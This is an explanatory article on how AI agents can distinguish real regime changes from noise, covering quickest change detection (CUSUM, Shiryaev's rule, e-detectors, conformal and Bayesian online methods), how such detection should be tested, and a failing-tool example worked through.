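# Can AI agents tell a real change in their environment from noise?

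## What is a regime change, and how does it differ from noise?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It searches, reads files, calls other software and uses the results to choose its next step. As it goes, it forms expectations about how often a tool works, what a column of data means or which rule the task follows. Any of these expectations can stop being true partway through the task. Statisticians were already studying how to tell such a change from bad luck by the early 1930s, when Walter Shewhart's control charts were used to detect problems on production lines, and psychologists have since studied how well people do it.

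Suppose an agent looks up customer addresses with a tool that normally fails one time in ten, and the tool has just failed three times in a row. The error messages look the same whether the service behind the tool has broken or the failures are due to chance. If the service has broken, the agent should look up addresses another way, but if the failures are due to chance, switching would mean abandoning a tool that still works nine times in ten.

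### Regimes, outliers and drift

A regime is a period during which the process producing the observations stays the same. While a tool's failure rate stays at one in ten, the agent using it is in a single regime, and the variation between successful and failed calls is noise. If the failure rate rises to one in two and stays there, a new regime has begun. The moment it begins is called a regime change, or change point. It is a silent change if there is no notice of it in a message, error text or documentation.

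A regime change differs from noise much more in how long it lasts than in how large it is. Suppose an agent's tool usually answers in two seconds and one call takes ninety. If the next call takes two seconds again, the slow one was an outlier, a single extreme observation that doesn't help predict what comes next. Machine-learning researchers use "concept drift" for changes over time in the process behind the data, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly excludes one-off deviations from it.

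Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019) studied this distinction in people in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*. Participants placed a shield to block shots from a cannon they could not see. In some blocks, the cannon occasionally changed its aim and kept the new one. In others, its aim drifted slowly and a ball occasionally landed somewhere random. A ball far from the shield was equally surprising in both, but the right response was to move the shield a long way in the first kind of block and hardly at all in the second. Participants did roughly that. They could do so because they knew which kind of surprise to expect, but an agent with a failing tool often does not.

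Persistence also depends on how often the agent observes its environment. A ten-minute outage of a tool is a regime lasting hundreds of observations for an agent that calls the tool every second, but a single odd failure for one that calls it once a day.

Some changes happen slowly. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) separates gradual drift, in which an old and a new source are both active for a while, from incremental drift, in which the source moves through intermediate steps. Drift is gradual if a tool's provider is moving traffic to a faulty new server, so that a few calls land on it at first and more do later. It is incremental if the tool's failure rate rises from 10% to 12% to 15%. Gradual drift is hard to detect early on, because the first few observations from the new source are easy to mistake for noise. Regimes can also recur. If a tool breaks every night during maintenance,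 the agent has good reason to save its old expectations, because they will be right again by morning.

Volatility is how fast or how often the underlying process changes, and stochasticity is how much observations scatter around an unchanged process. For abrupt changes, the usual measure of volatility is the hazard rate, the probability of a regime change at any given step. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* that learners confuse volatility and stochasticity because both make outcomes harder to predict. But a learner should give the latest observation more weight in a volatile environment and less in a stochastic one.

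The order of the observations separates a regime change from noise. Response times of 2, 2, 9, 9, 10 and 9 seconds suggest that the process shifted to a new level and stayed there, while times of 2, 9, 1, 10, 2 and 9 suggest noise. Volatility raises the correlation between consecutive outcomes, and stochasticity lowers it. Successes and failures carry less information than response times because, as Piray and Daw note, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its average. The agent with the address tool therefore can't tell from one failure whether it was unusually bad, and can only look at how failures cluster.

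### What the agent has to go on

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its context, the text it receives at each step of a task. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles the context from the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the record of earlier tool calls and their results, and sometimes notes from past sessions. The model produces an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next step.

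The weights normally stay fixed throughout. Changing them takes a separate training process, and a single model usually serves many users at once. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents in changing environments, write the arrangement as

π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), with θ fixed,

where π_θ gives the probability of each action a_t, o_t is the current observation, C_t is the context and θ stands for the weights. If θ cannot move, then anything the agent learns about its tool on Tuesday afternoon has to come in through o_t and C_t. Researchers call this in-context learning: adapting to the examples or events in the prompt without any change to the model's weights.

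Context space is limited, so long-running agents also keep material outside it, in notes or in code they have written. This lets an agent get better at its job without a new model, as Wang (2026) observes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* The agent can also get worse if its notes go out of date.

More history gives an agent more evidence while its environment is stable, but after a change, that history supports the wrong conclusion. The agent's context may hold a hundred old calls, ninety of them successful, and three recent failures, with nothing in the text to mark when the old record stopped applying. Run and Ding therefore count a piece of context as valid only if using it improves decisions in the current environment. Age alone doesn't determine whether context is valid, because old regimes can return.

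### Two ways of being wrong

The agent can declare a change when none has happened, which is a false alarm. It can also miss a real change or detect it late. The number of observations between a change and its detection is the detection delay.

A crude rule shows how the errors trade against each other. Let the agent give up on the tool after some number of failures in a row, and suppose that calls fail independently of one another. Simple probability then gives these averages:

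| Failures in a row before the alarm | Calls until a false alarm, if the tool still fails 1 time in 10 | Calls until detection, if the tool now fails 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 110 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 30 |

Each extra failure that the rule requires makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer, but it also lengthens the delay, which triples at the first step and slightly more than doubles at each later one. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The second row is good enough for an agent that loses a few seconds by checking a healthy tool, but the fourth is probably better for an agent whose alarm wakes an engineer at night.

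Better detection rules can shorten the delay without raising the rate of false alarms, but every rule still has to trade one against the other, and mathematicians have proved limits on how short the delay can be for a given rate of false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes the standard compromise, which is to fix a tolerable level of false alarms and then make the average delay as short as possible. Whether a delay is short depends on the setting. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a delay of 60 observations means two months if they arrive daily and one second if they arrive 60 times a second.

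### How much a failure says

The rule in the table discards information. It disregards all earlier failures after a single success, and it ignores failures that are close together but not consecutive. A better way to weigh each observation is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't.

Suppose the address tool either still fails one time in ten or now fails half the time. A failure is five times as likely if the tool has changed, because its probability is 0.5 rather than 0.1. If calls are independent, the ratios multiply, so three failures in a row are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely if the tool has changed. A success is evidence against a change, because its probability is 0.5 after the change and 0.9 before it, a ratio of about 0.56. Three successes more than cancel one failure.

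How strongly three failures suggest a regime change depends on which change the agent is considering. Suppose a tool normally fails one time in ten. If its failure rate has risen to one in five, each failure is twice as likely as before, so three failures are only 8 times as likely under the new regime as under the old one. If the tool has stopped working completely, three failures are 1,000 times as likely, but a single success rules that hypothesis out. Small changes are hard to detect because each observation is nearly as likely under the old regime as under the new one.

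In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) varied the same quantity, which they call signal diagnosticity, in an experiment with people. Participants saw red and blue balls and judged whether the source had switched from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one. A blue ball was 1.5 times as likely after the switch as before it when the urns were split 60 to 40, and nine times as likely when they were split 90 to 10.

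The odds that the tool has changed depend on how often tools break as well as on the ratio of 125, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two. If only one tool in a thousand had broken by this point in a job, an unlucky run would still be the more likely explanation. The ratio also assumes that failures are independent. Real failures often come in clumps, for instance during a brief network fault, and then the second and third add much less evidence than the first.

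### Representing a change, saying so, and acting on it

"The agent noticed the change" can mean three things, none of which guarantees the others. The model may represent the change, meaning that its internal activity differs between a changed and an unchanged environment. The agent may say that the environment has changed, either when asked or unprompted. Or it may act on the change by switching tools, correcting its notes or retesting its assumptions.

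A signal of surprise does not necessarily represent a change. Nassar and colleagues recorded brain activity during the cannon task and found that an electrical response called the P300 grew after surprising shots, whether the cannon's aim had changed or the shot was a stray. A larger response accompanied more learning when the aim could jump, and less learning when stray shots were the likelier cause, so the response alone did not distinguish a change from an outlier. Similarly, a spike of activity inside a language model after a surprising input does not by itself show which of the two the model has registered.

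*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) gives the clearest example of the gap between saying that an environment has changed and acting on the change. The researchers had agents write programs that ran without any model watching, along with runtime checks meant to flag broken assumptions. They then altered the environment and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half its original score. In programs that the coding agent Codex wrote for the arcade game Seaquest, the checks missed 52% of failures. Yet when Codex was given unlabelled records of such runs, it said that the environment had changed in all 120 failing episodes and in none of the unchanged ones. In another set of Seaquest failures, 77 had raised no alarm. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what was different, it repaired 69 of them.

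The agent could recognise the change and repair the damage, but it lacked an alarm to connect the two, partly because of its instructions. When the researchers told Codex that the checks were the only thing that would call it back, misses in newly written Seaquest programs fell from 69% to 6%. Looking only at the original alarms would have badly underrated the agent, while only asking it questions would have overrated the system it built.

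Agents can also fail after detecting a change. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent with a dedicated mechanism that fires when recent observations contradict its current theory of a task. In four cases, the mechanism correctly detected a rule change, but the agent still failed because it settled on the wrong new rule or ran out of steps.

### What a fair test has to report

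A fair test needs to measure at least the share of real changes the agent detects, how long it takes to detect them, and its false alarm rate on matched runs where nothing changed. It is easy to score well on any one of these alone. For example, an agent that declares a change at every step detects every real change immediately, but it also raises constant false alarms.

Published numbers often cover only part of this. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) reports that the average delay in a simulation fell from about 5 observations to about 1 as the warning signal grew clearer. Every run contained only the degraded tool, so the simulation couldn't measure false alarms, as the paper points out. The runs also started from even odds that the tool had already degraded, a high starting probability that shortens the delay. *Separable Pathways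 for Causal Reasoning* reports a "sensitivity" of 100% for its mechanism, meaning that the mechanism had fired before every successful adaptation. Unlike a usual detection rate, this figure excludes changes that the agent missed and never adapted to.

Average detection delay can also mislead, because it leaves out runs in which the change was missed. In one case in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only one of three runs triggered any detection, and that one came long after the change. The paper therefore reports the number of detections alongside the delay. It also compares shifted runs with matched runs that had no shift. The urn experiment by Wang and colleagues used a similar control, in which a separate group made the same probability judgements about urns that could not switch. This let the researchers separate brain activity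 related to change from activity related to judging colours.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, formalises these requirements as "regime awareness". It has three parts: the detection rate for real shifts, the response latency between detection and a change in behaviour, and the rate of false detections. The test stream should mix stretches with and without shifts, include both sharp changes and slow drift, and give the system no hint of which is which. The latency measure excludes the time taken to detect a shift, so an agent that took 500 observations to notice a change and then reacted at once would score perfectly on it. Detection time should therefore be reported separately, as should the time until performance recovers. Run and Ding measure recovery time from the change itself, against what an ideal agent would achieve in the new regime.

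A test should also establish that the agent had learned the old regime before it ended. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks whose hidden rules change without warning, and runs the same tasks without the change for comparison. The weakest models scored less than one percentage point higher when the rules stayed the same. They had barely learned the original rule, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether they can detect a new one.

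Some real changes are harmless. Cao and colleagues tried a general-purpose monitor that was excellent by the usual measures, missing only 5% of the Seaquest failures and raising false alarms on at most 3% of unchanged episodes. But it also raised an alarm for 69% of the program-and-change pairs in which the program still worked well. These alarms were unnecessary, though not false, because the environment had changed. Only a test that includes harmless changes will reveal them.

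## How fast can any detector separate a change from noise?

A detection delay of 50 calls can be good or bad, depending on how much the tool has changed and how many false alarms its user will accept. The theory of quickest change detection provides a benchmark, the shortest average delay that any detector can achieve at a given rate of false alarms. The basic theory assumes independent observations, a single permanent change, and a detector that knows the distribution of observations both before and after the change, though an agent rarely knows both.

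### Page's cumulative sum

Shewhart's control charts judge each measurement on its own, which makes them slow to pick up small shifts. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead. His method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, write it as

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + log L(x_n)), with W_0 = 0,

where L(x_n) is the likelihood ratio of the nth observation. At each observation, the detector adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running sum, resets the sum to zero if it has gone negative, and raises an alarm if it has reached a threshold b. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios themselves.

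Suppose again that the address tool normally fails one time in ten and may now fail half the time, and that the alarm threshold is 6.91. Each failure adds log 5, or 1.61, to the sum, and each success subtracts 0.59. If three calls fail, one succeeds and two more fail, the running sum is 1.61, 3.22, 4.83, 4.24, 5.85, 7.46, and the alarm comes at the sixth call.

The resets prevent a long run of healthy calls from delaying the alarm. While the tool is healthy, each call lowers the sum by 0.37 on average, so without resets, 1,000 healthy calls would leave the sum near −368. If the tool then broke, each call would raise the sum by about 0.51 on average, and it would take about 720 calls just to get back to zero.

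The last reset before an alarm also gives a rough date for the change, which an agent needs to decide how much of its history to discard. In *Conformal changepoint localization*, Hore and Ramdas (2026) use a completed record to construct a range of plausible dates that has a guaranteed probability of including the true one. Their method does not require knowing the distribution before or after the change, but it assumes that a change occurred.

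### Where the logarithm comes from

The mean time to false alarm, written γ, is the average number of observations before an alarm when no change ever happens. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how different the new distribution f₁ is from the old one f₀. It is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation drawn from the new distribution:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For the tool that now fails half the time, it is 0.5 × log 5 + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats per call. It depends on the direction of the change, and for a tool that recovers from 50% failures to 10% it is only 0.37 nats per call, so a recovery takes more calls to establish than the original breakdown.

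A gambling argument connects the threshold to false alarms. Before every call, a gambler bets one new dollar that the tool has broken, and leaves all the money from earlier bets in play. A failure multiplies the money by 5, and a success multiplies it by 0.56. While the tool is healthy, this is a fair bet, because 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56 is 1 (up to rounding). After n calls, the gambler has therefore put in n dollars and holds n dollars on average. If the gambler quits on reaching $1,000, the amount put in by then must also average at least $1,000. At one dollar per call, the average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 calls.

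Statisticians call the gambler's total the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the most successful stake. That stake can never be worth more than the total, so CUSUM with a threshold of log 1,000 = 6.91 raises false alarms no more often than the total does with a threshold of 1,000. In general, a CUSUM threshold of log γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ.

After the change, the sum rises by D per call on average and has to climb to log γ. Wald's identity, a standard result about sums of independent terms, says that the average sum at the moment of stopping equals the average number of terms multiplied by the average term. Leaving aside the resets and the amount by which the last call overshoots the threshold, this gives

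average delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁‖f₀).

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of calls between false alarms, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer, from one per 1,000 calls to one per million, only doubles the delay.

### What Lorden, Moustakides and Shiryaev proved

When false alarms are very rare, no detector can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Lorden (1971) proved this in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measuring delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is that its sum is at zero when the change occurs. Lorden showed that as γ grows, no detector can beat a delay of log γ / D by any fixed percentage, and that CUSUM achieves this delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes how the proof turns one-sided hypothesis tests into change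 detectors.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every γ, not just large γ. The threshold must be set so that the mean time to false alarm equals γ.

Lorden's measure corresponds to an adversary who watches the observations and breaks the tool when the change will take longest to detect. Moshe Pollak later proposed a less pessimistic measure, which still takes the worst time for the change but averages over the observations before it. The optimality results for CUSUM don't carry over exactly to Pollak's measure. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the exact results for Shiryaev–Roberts detectors concern related criteria and leave Pollak's original problem unsolved at finite γ. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is about log γ /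 D under both measures.

Albert Shiryaev had already solved a different version in 1963, in which the change arrives at random with a constant hazard rate ρ. He limited the probability α that the alarm comes before the change, rather than the average time between false alarms. His solution, which Karunamuni and Zhang summarise in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has already happened, given the observations, passes a fixed level. For small α, the delay is about log(1/α) / (D + |log(1 − ρ)|), so a higher hazard rate shortens it. In a simulation by Veeravalli and Banerjee, with a hazard rate of 1% and a shift of one standard deviation, cutting the false-alarm probability from 0.56% to 0.00056% raised the average delay from 13.9 observations to 27.6.

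An agent that knows roughly how often its tools break can use Shiryaev's rule, and it can also check less often. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version of the rule that skips observations while the probability of a change is low. In their examples, this version used fewer than half as many observations before the change, and its detection delay stayed within 10% of the original rule's.

### The failing tool, worked through

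The table applies log γ / D to a tool that used to fail one time in ten. The last column is for an agent that monitors 100 such tools, calls each once per round, and allows one false alarm per 1,000 rounds across all of them.

| New failure rate | Divergence (nats per call) | Delay in calls, one tool watched | Delay in calls, 100 tools watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.012 | 565 | 941 |
| 20% | 0.044 | 156 | 259 |
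| 30% | 0.154 | 45 | 75 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 14 | 23 |
| 100% | 2.303 | 3 | 5 |

The size of the change affects the detection delay more than any other factor. For small changes, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change, so halving the rise, from ten percentage points to five, makes the delay more than three times as long.

Watching many assumptions at once adds comparatively little delay. If each of 100 detectors raised a false alarm every 1,000 rounds, the agent would get one about every ten rounds. To bring the overall rate back to one per 1,000 rounds, each detector has to raise false alarms a hundred times less often, which adds log(100) to its threshold and log(100)/D to its delay. The added delay is 9 calls for a tool that now fails half the time and 104 calls for one that now fails one time in five.

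These estimates assume that false alarms are rare, and at one false alarm per 1,000 calls they overstate the shortest achievable delay. A threshold of log 1,000 guarantees at least 1,000 calls between false alarms, and in practice there are more. With the threshold lowered until false alarms occur about once per 1,000 calls, CUSUM detects the rise to 50% in about 10 calls and the rise to 20% in about 60. The rule of three failures in a row, which raises a false alarm every 1,110 calls, takes 14 calls to detect the rise to 50% and 155 to detect the rise to 20%.

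### When the distributions are unknown

An agent may know that its tool used to fail one time in ten but not how often it fails now. A generalised likelihood ratio test tries every possible start time for the change and every new failure rate, and scores the combination that fits best. A mixture test averages over the possible rates instead. For standard families of distributions, Lorden proved that the generalised likelihood ratio test matches log γ / D for each possible new rate when false alarms are rare, as if the detector had known the rate. Both tests need past observations as well as a running sum, although T. L. Lai later showed that a suitably chosen window of recent observations is enough.

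Uncertainty about the old distribution is harder to handle because the false-alarm rate depends on that distribution. In *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, Mei (2006) reversed the usual problem by fixing the delay for a given new distribution and minimising false alarms across the possible old ones. In that formulation, the generalised likelihood ratio test is no longer asymptotically optimal.

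Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, keep the gambler's argument and drop most of the assumptions around it. An e-detector is a running total M that never goes negative and satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ, as long as no change has happened. In gambling terms, the average winnings never exceed the average amount staked. Raising the alarm when M reaches γ then guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. This holds for any finite γ, and it doesn't require independent observations. For a tool that succeeds or fails, it is enough that the chance of failure on the next call stays at or below a stated limit until the change, whatever has happened so far. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the calculation for 100 tools still works if their failures are related.

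Their worked example is a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. They assumed that the team's average points margin had been −1 or worse and that no margin would exceed 80 points, and they looked for a rise in the average to above +1. They needed no further model of how scores vary from game to game. The detector, set to allow one false alarm per 1,000 games, raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

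Shin and colleagues also give an upper bound on the delay that holds even when false alarms aren't rare. When the detector is given both failure rates and calls are independent, this bound is about 19 calls for the rise to 50% and 210 for the rise to 20%.

In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) go further by letting the old and new distributions be any two members of the same broad class. Their detector still controls false alarms, and for changes that come late enough, its delay is the best possible to first order. It can't guarantee that delay for early changes. If a tool broke before the agent's first call, its record looks exactly like that of a tool that was always bad, so no detector can find the change without outside information.

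Conformal methods assume even less about the shape of the data. They rank each new observation, or a score computed from it, among all those seen so far. If the order of the observations carries no information, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets on unusual ranks can't expect to profit. *Testing randomness* (2019) applies CUSUM to the gambler's winnings instead of a likelihood ratio, and *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) shows that the false-alarm guarantee is exact but can fail for a closely related variant.

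The main weakness of conformal detectors has been their speed. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that older conformal detectors can have delays proportional to the square root of γ rather than its logarithm. Their replacement restarts the betting at every observation and learns how to score the data as it goes. For independent observations and late changes, it achieves a delay of log γ / D even when neither distribution is known. Early changes are difficult for this detector too, because observations from the new regime accumulate until they become the standard of comparison and stop looking unusual.

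Apart from Shiryaev's rule, the detectors described so far control the average time between false alarms. An agent whose alarm triggers something irreversible may need to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that a detector can do this, but its detection delay then grows with the logarithm of how long the process ran before changing, so a broken tool takes longer to detect if it fails after a million calls than after a thousand.

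### Where an agent's data break the assumptions

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that calls fail independently. Suppose a healthy tool still fails 10% of the time overall, but after half of all failures the next call fails too, because network faults last for more than one call. After a failure, the gambler's bet is no longer fair and pays $2.78 on average for every dollar. The three-in-a-row rule raises a false alarm about every 78 calls instead of every 1,110.

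A detector can still work well when observations depend on earlier ones, if it models that dependence correctly. Lai extended the theory to such observations in 1998, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of his work, explains that CUSUM remains optimal to first order under suitable conditions. The likelihood ratio then has to use the probability of each observation given the ones before it. An agent would need to know how failures cluster when a tool is healthy, which takes a long record of the healthy tool to learn.

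E-detectors tolerate some dependence, but they lose their guarantee when failures cluster, because the chance of another failure right after one rises to 50%, well above the stated limit of 10%. Raising the limit to 50% would restore the guarantee, but the detector would then miss a rise to 50%. Conformal methods also fail here, because they assume that the order of outcomes carries no information, which is false when failures cluster.

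The delay results are more fragile than the false-alarm guarantees. Shin and colleagues' delay results assume that observations after the change are independent of the earlier ones and keep a stable distribution. An agent's own actions disturb both conditions, for instance when it retries failed calls or saves the hardest queries until last. Harder queries can also raise the failure rate of a tool that hasn't changed. If the detector receives only successes and failures, the agent could then mistake a correctly detected change in the data for a change in the tool.

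An environment may also change repeatedly. Pambukyan and Nersisyan (2026), in *Sliding-Window Detection of Hidden Regimes Under Stochastic Switching*, study a detector that averages the last m observations and picks whichever of two known regimes has the closer mean. A longer window averages out more noise but is more likely to include a switch between regimes. They prove that a switch inside the window causes an error exactly half the time, averaged over its possible positions and both directions. With one switch per 1,000 observations, switches inside a 21-observation window therefore add at most one percentage point to the error rate. When switches are rare and the noise follows a bell curve, the detector with the best window length makes about twice as many errors as the ideal method.

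### How slow is too slow?

When a tool's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, CUSUM takes about 60 calls to detect the change, even if it knows both rates in advance and may raise a false alarm every 1,000 calls. An agent that keeps using the tool for that long therefore isn't necessarily inattentive. To react reliably within 15 calls, an agent would have to raise false alarms far more often or use something besides the record of successes and failures, such as the wording of the error messages. If the failure rate rises to 50% instead, CUSUM needs only about 10 calls, so taking 60 would be poor.

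The long wait to detect the smaller change also causes fewer extra failures than its length suggests. The rise to 20% causes about six over 60 calls, and the rise to 50% causes about four in the 10 calls CUSUM takes to detect it. A test that allows an agent only 30 calls after the smaller change would mostly measure how readily the agent raises alarms.

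## How much should one surprising observation change a belief?

A detector such as CUSUM either raises an alarm or does not. But an agent deciding whether to call its address tool again needs an estimate of how likely the next call is to fail, and it should update that estimate after every result. Bayes' rule gives the correct size for each update, but only if the agent knows roughly how often its tools break.

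### Three failures, two hazard rates

Suppose again that the tool fails one time in ten while it is healthy and half the time once it has broken. Just before each call, a healthy tool breaks with probability h, the hazard rate. The agent updates p, its probability that the tool has broken, in two steps. Before the call, it raises p to p + (1 − p)h, because the tool may have broken since the last result. After the call, it converts this probability into odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is 5 for a failure and 0.56 for a success.

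The table shows the result for an agent that was certain, before the first failure, that the tool was healthy.

| Failures in a row | Probability of a change, hazard rate 1 in 100 | Probability of a change, hazard rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

After three failures, an agent whose tools break once in 100 calls should think that the tool has probably broken. If its tools break once in 1,000 calls, it should attribute the failures to chance until the fifth, when the probability of a change passes one half. We therefore can't tell whether an agent overreacted without knowing how often its tools break.

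The hazard rate also limits how sure the agent can become that nothing has changed. With a rate of 1 in 100, the probability of a break never falls below about 1.3%, however many calls have succeeded, because the tool may have broken a moment ago. Starting from there rather than from certainty, three failures raise the probability to 0.76. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* gives the equivalent rule for a source that can switch back and forth between two states:

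L_n = ψ(L_{n−1}, H) + LLR_n.

Here L is the log odds, LLR_n is the log-likelihood ratio of the newest observation, and ψ is the old belief after allowing for a possible switch at hazard rate H. If H is 1 in 100, ψ can't exceed the log of 99 to 1 odds, so the agent can change its mind within a few calls even after a very long healthy record. The resets in CUSUM have the same effect.

### Keeping track of the time since the last change

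An agent usually doesn't know how often a broken tool will fail. Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) solves this more general problem by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last change. The method assigns a probability to every possible run length and, for each one, estimates the failure rate using only the observations since the supposed change.

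At each new observation, a run either continues or ends:

P(r_t = r_{t−1} + 1, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t−1}, x_{1:t−1}) × π × (1 − H)

P(r_t = 0, x_{1:t}) = Σ P(r_{t−1}, x_{1:t−1}) × π × H

Here r_t is the run length after observation t, x_{1:t} is everything observed so far, H is the hazard rate, and π is the probability of the new observation under the estimate belonging to run length r_{t−1}. The sum in the second line runs over all previous run lengths. Dividing every result by their total gives the probability of each run length. The forecast then averages over all of them:

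P(x_{t+1} | x_{1:t}) = Σ P(x_{t+1} | r_t, observations in the run) × P(r_t | x_{1:t}).

Suppose that the agent has made 100 calls in a single regime, ten of which failed, and that the next three calls all fail. Let the hazard rate be 1 in 100, and let every failure rate be equally likely in a new regime. The method then gives these figures:

| Calls since the last change | Probability | Forecast that the next call fails |
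|---|---|---|
| 103 (no change) | 34% | 13% |
| 3 | 55% | 80% |
| 2 | 8% | 75% |
| 1 | 2% | 67% |
| 0 | 1% | 50% |

After the third failure, the averaged forecast is a 56% chance that the next call will fail, so an agent with a backup tool that fails 40% of the time should switch to the backup. If it tries the original once more and the call succeeds, the forecast falls to 30%, and the agent should go back to the original. The forecast falls this far because a success is much more likely if the tool is unchanged than if it now fails 80% of the time. The agent can make both choices without deciding whether the tool has changed.

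The user has to supply the hazard rate. Adams and MacKay set it to 1 in 250 for 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. The most probable run length dropped to zero close to the abrupt shifts between layers of rock. They used the same rate for daily stock-market returns and 1 in 1,000 for weekly data on coal-mining disasters. An agent with a new tool has no such figure, and the first table shows how much the result depends on it.

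Another assumption is that each regime starts afresh. After an update, a tool may well behave much as it did before, so some of the old record could still be useful. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) treats what a method tracks and how much old knowledge it carries over as separate choices. Tracking run length and restarting fully after each change is one of many combinations, and others suit gradual change better.

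The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely ones once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000, which keeps the average amount of computation roughly proportional to the typical length of a regime. Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, approximate the full calculation with a few running averages, each with its own fixed learning rate. They also reported that this mixture matched people's predictions, but a *Correction* by Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) describes an error that affected some of the paper's results.

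### Forgetting at a fixed rate

A single running average is even simpler. After each call, the agent multiplies its old estimate of the failure rate by a discount factor λ and adds (1 − λ) times the new result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The weight of each past call shrinks exponentially with age. The learning rate, 1 − λ, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and the new result that each update closes.

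Raising the discount factor λ makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond to a change. With λ = 0.9, the estimate moves halfway to the tool's new failure rate in about seven calls. But while the tool steadily fails 10% of the time, the estimate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, the same as a plain average of the last 19 calls, so it often wanders between 3% and 17%. With λ = 0.99, the standard error falls to about two points, but the estimate takes about 69 calls to move halfway.

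Fixed forgetting also responds to a run of failures in the wrong pattern. Starting from 10%, an average with a discount factor of 0.9 rises to 19%, 27% and 34% over three consecutive failures. If the agent knows both failure rates and the hazard rate is 1 in 100, the Bayesian forecasts are 12%, 20% and 35%. The two end almost level, but the Bayesian forecast hardly moves after the first failure, which is probably noise, and rises faster with each further failure. With a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000, the Bayesian forecast reaches only 15% after the third failure, while the running average still reaches 34%.

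The running average doesn't detect changes, because it includes no separate hypothesis that the tool has changed. It gives no estimate of when a change happened or how likely one is. A discount factor is still a convenient one-number summary of how quickly a learner forgets, and researchers have fitted it to language models to measure this.

### When should learning speed up?

Fixed forgetting is the right method for one kind of environment. If the quantity being estimated drifts a little at every step and the observations scatter around it, both following a bell curve, the best possible estimator is the Kalman filter. As Piray and Daw set it out, its learning rate is

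α = (w + v) / (w + v + s),

where w is the learner's current uncertainty, v is the volatility and s is the stochasticity, all measured as variances. Raising v increases α, because the true value has probably moved since the last observation. Raising s decreases α, because each observation is less reliable.

If v and s stay constant, α settles at a value that depends only on their ratio. It is 0.62 when they are equal and about 0.1 when v is a hundredth of s. A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore close to ideal for a tool whose typical response time drifts between calls by about a tenth as much as individual response times vary around it.

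An agent that mistakes volatility for stochasticity, or the reverse, adjusts its learning rate in the wrong direction. Piray and Daw simulated learners that could represent only one of the two. The learner that could represent only volatility treated all scatter as change, so it learned faster as the data became noisier. The learner that could represent only stochasticity treated real change as noise, so it learned more slowly as the changes became larger. An agent would make the same mistake as the volatility-only learner if it responded to an erratic but unchanged tool by relying more and more on the last two or three calls.

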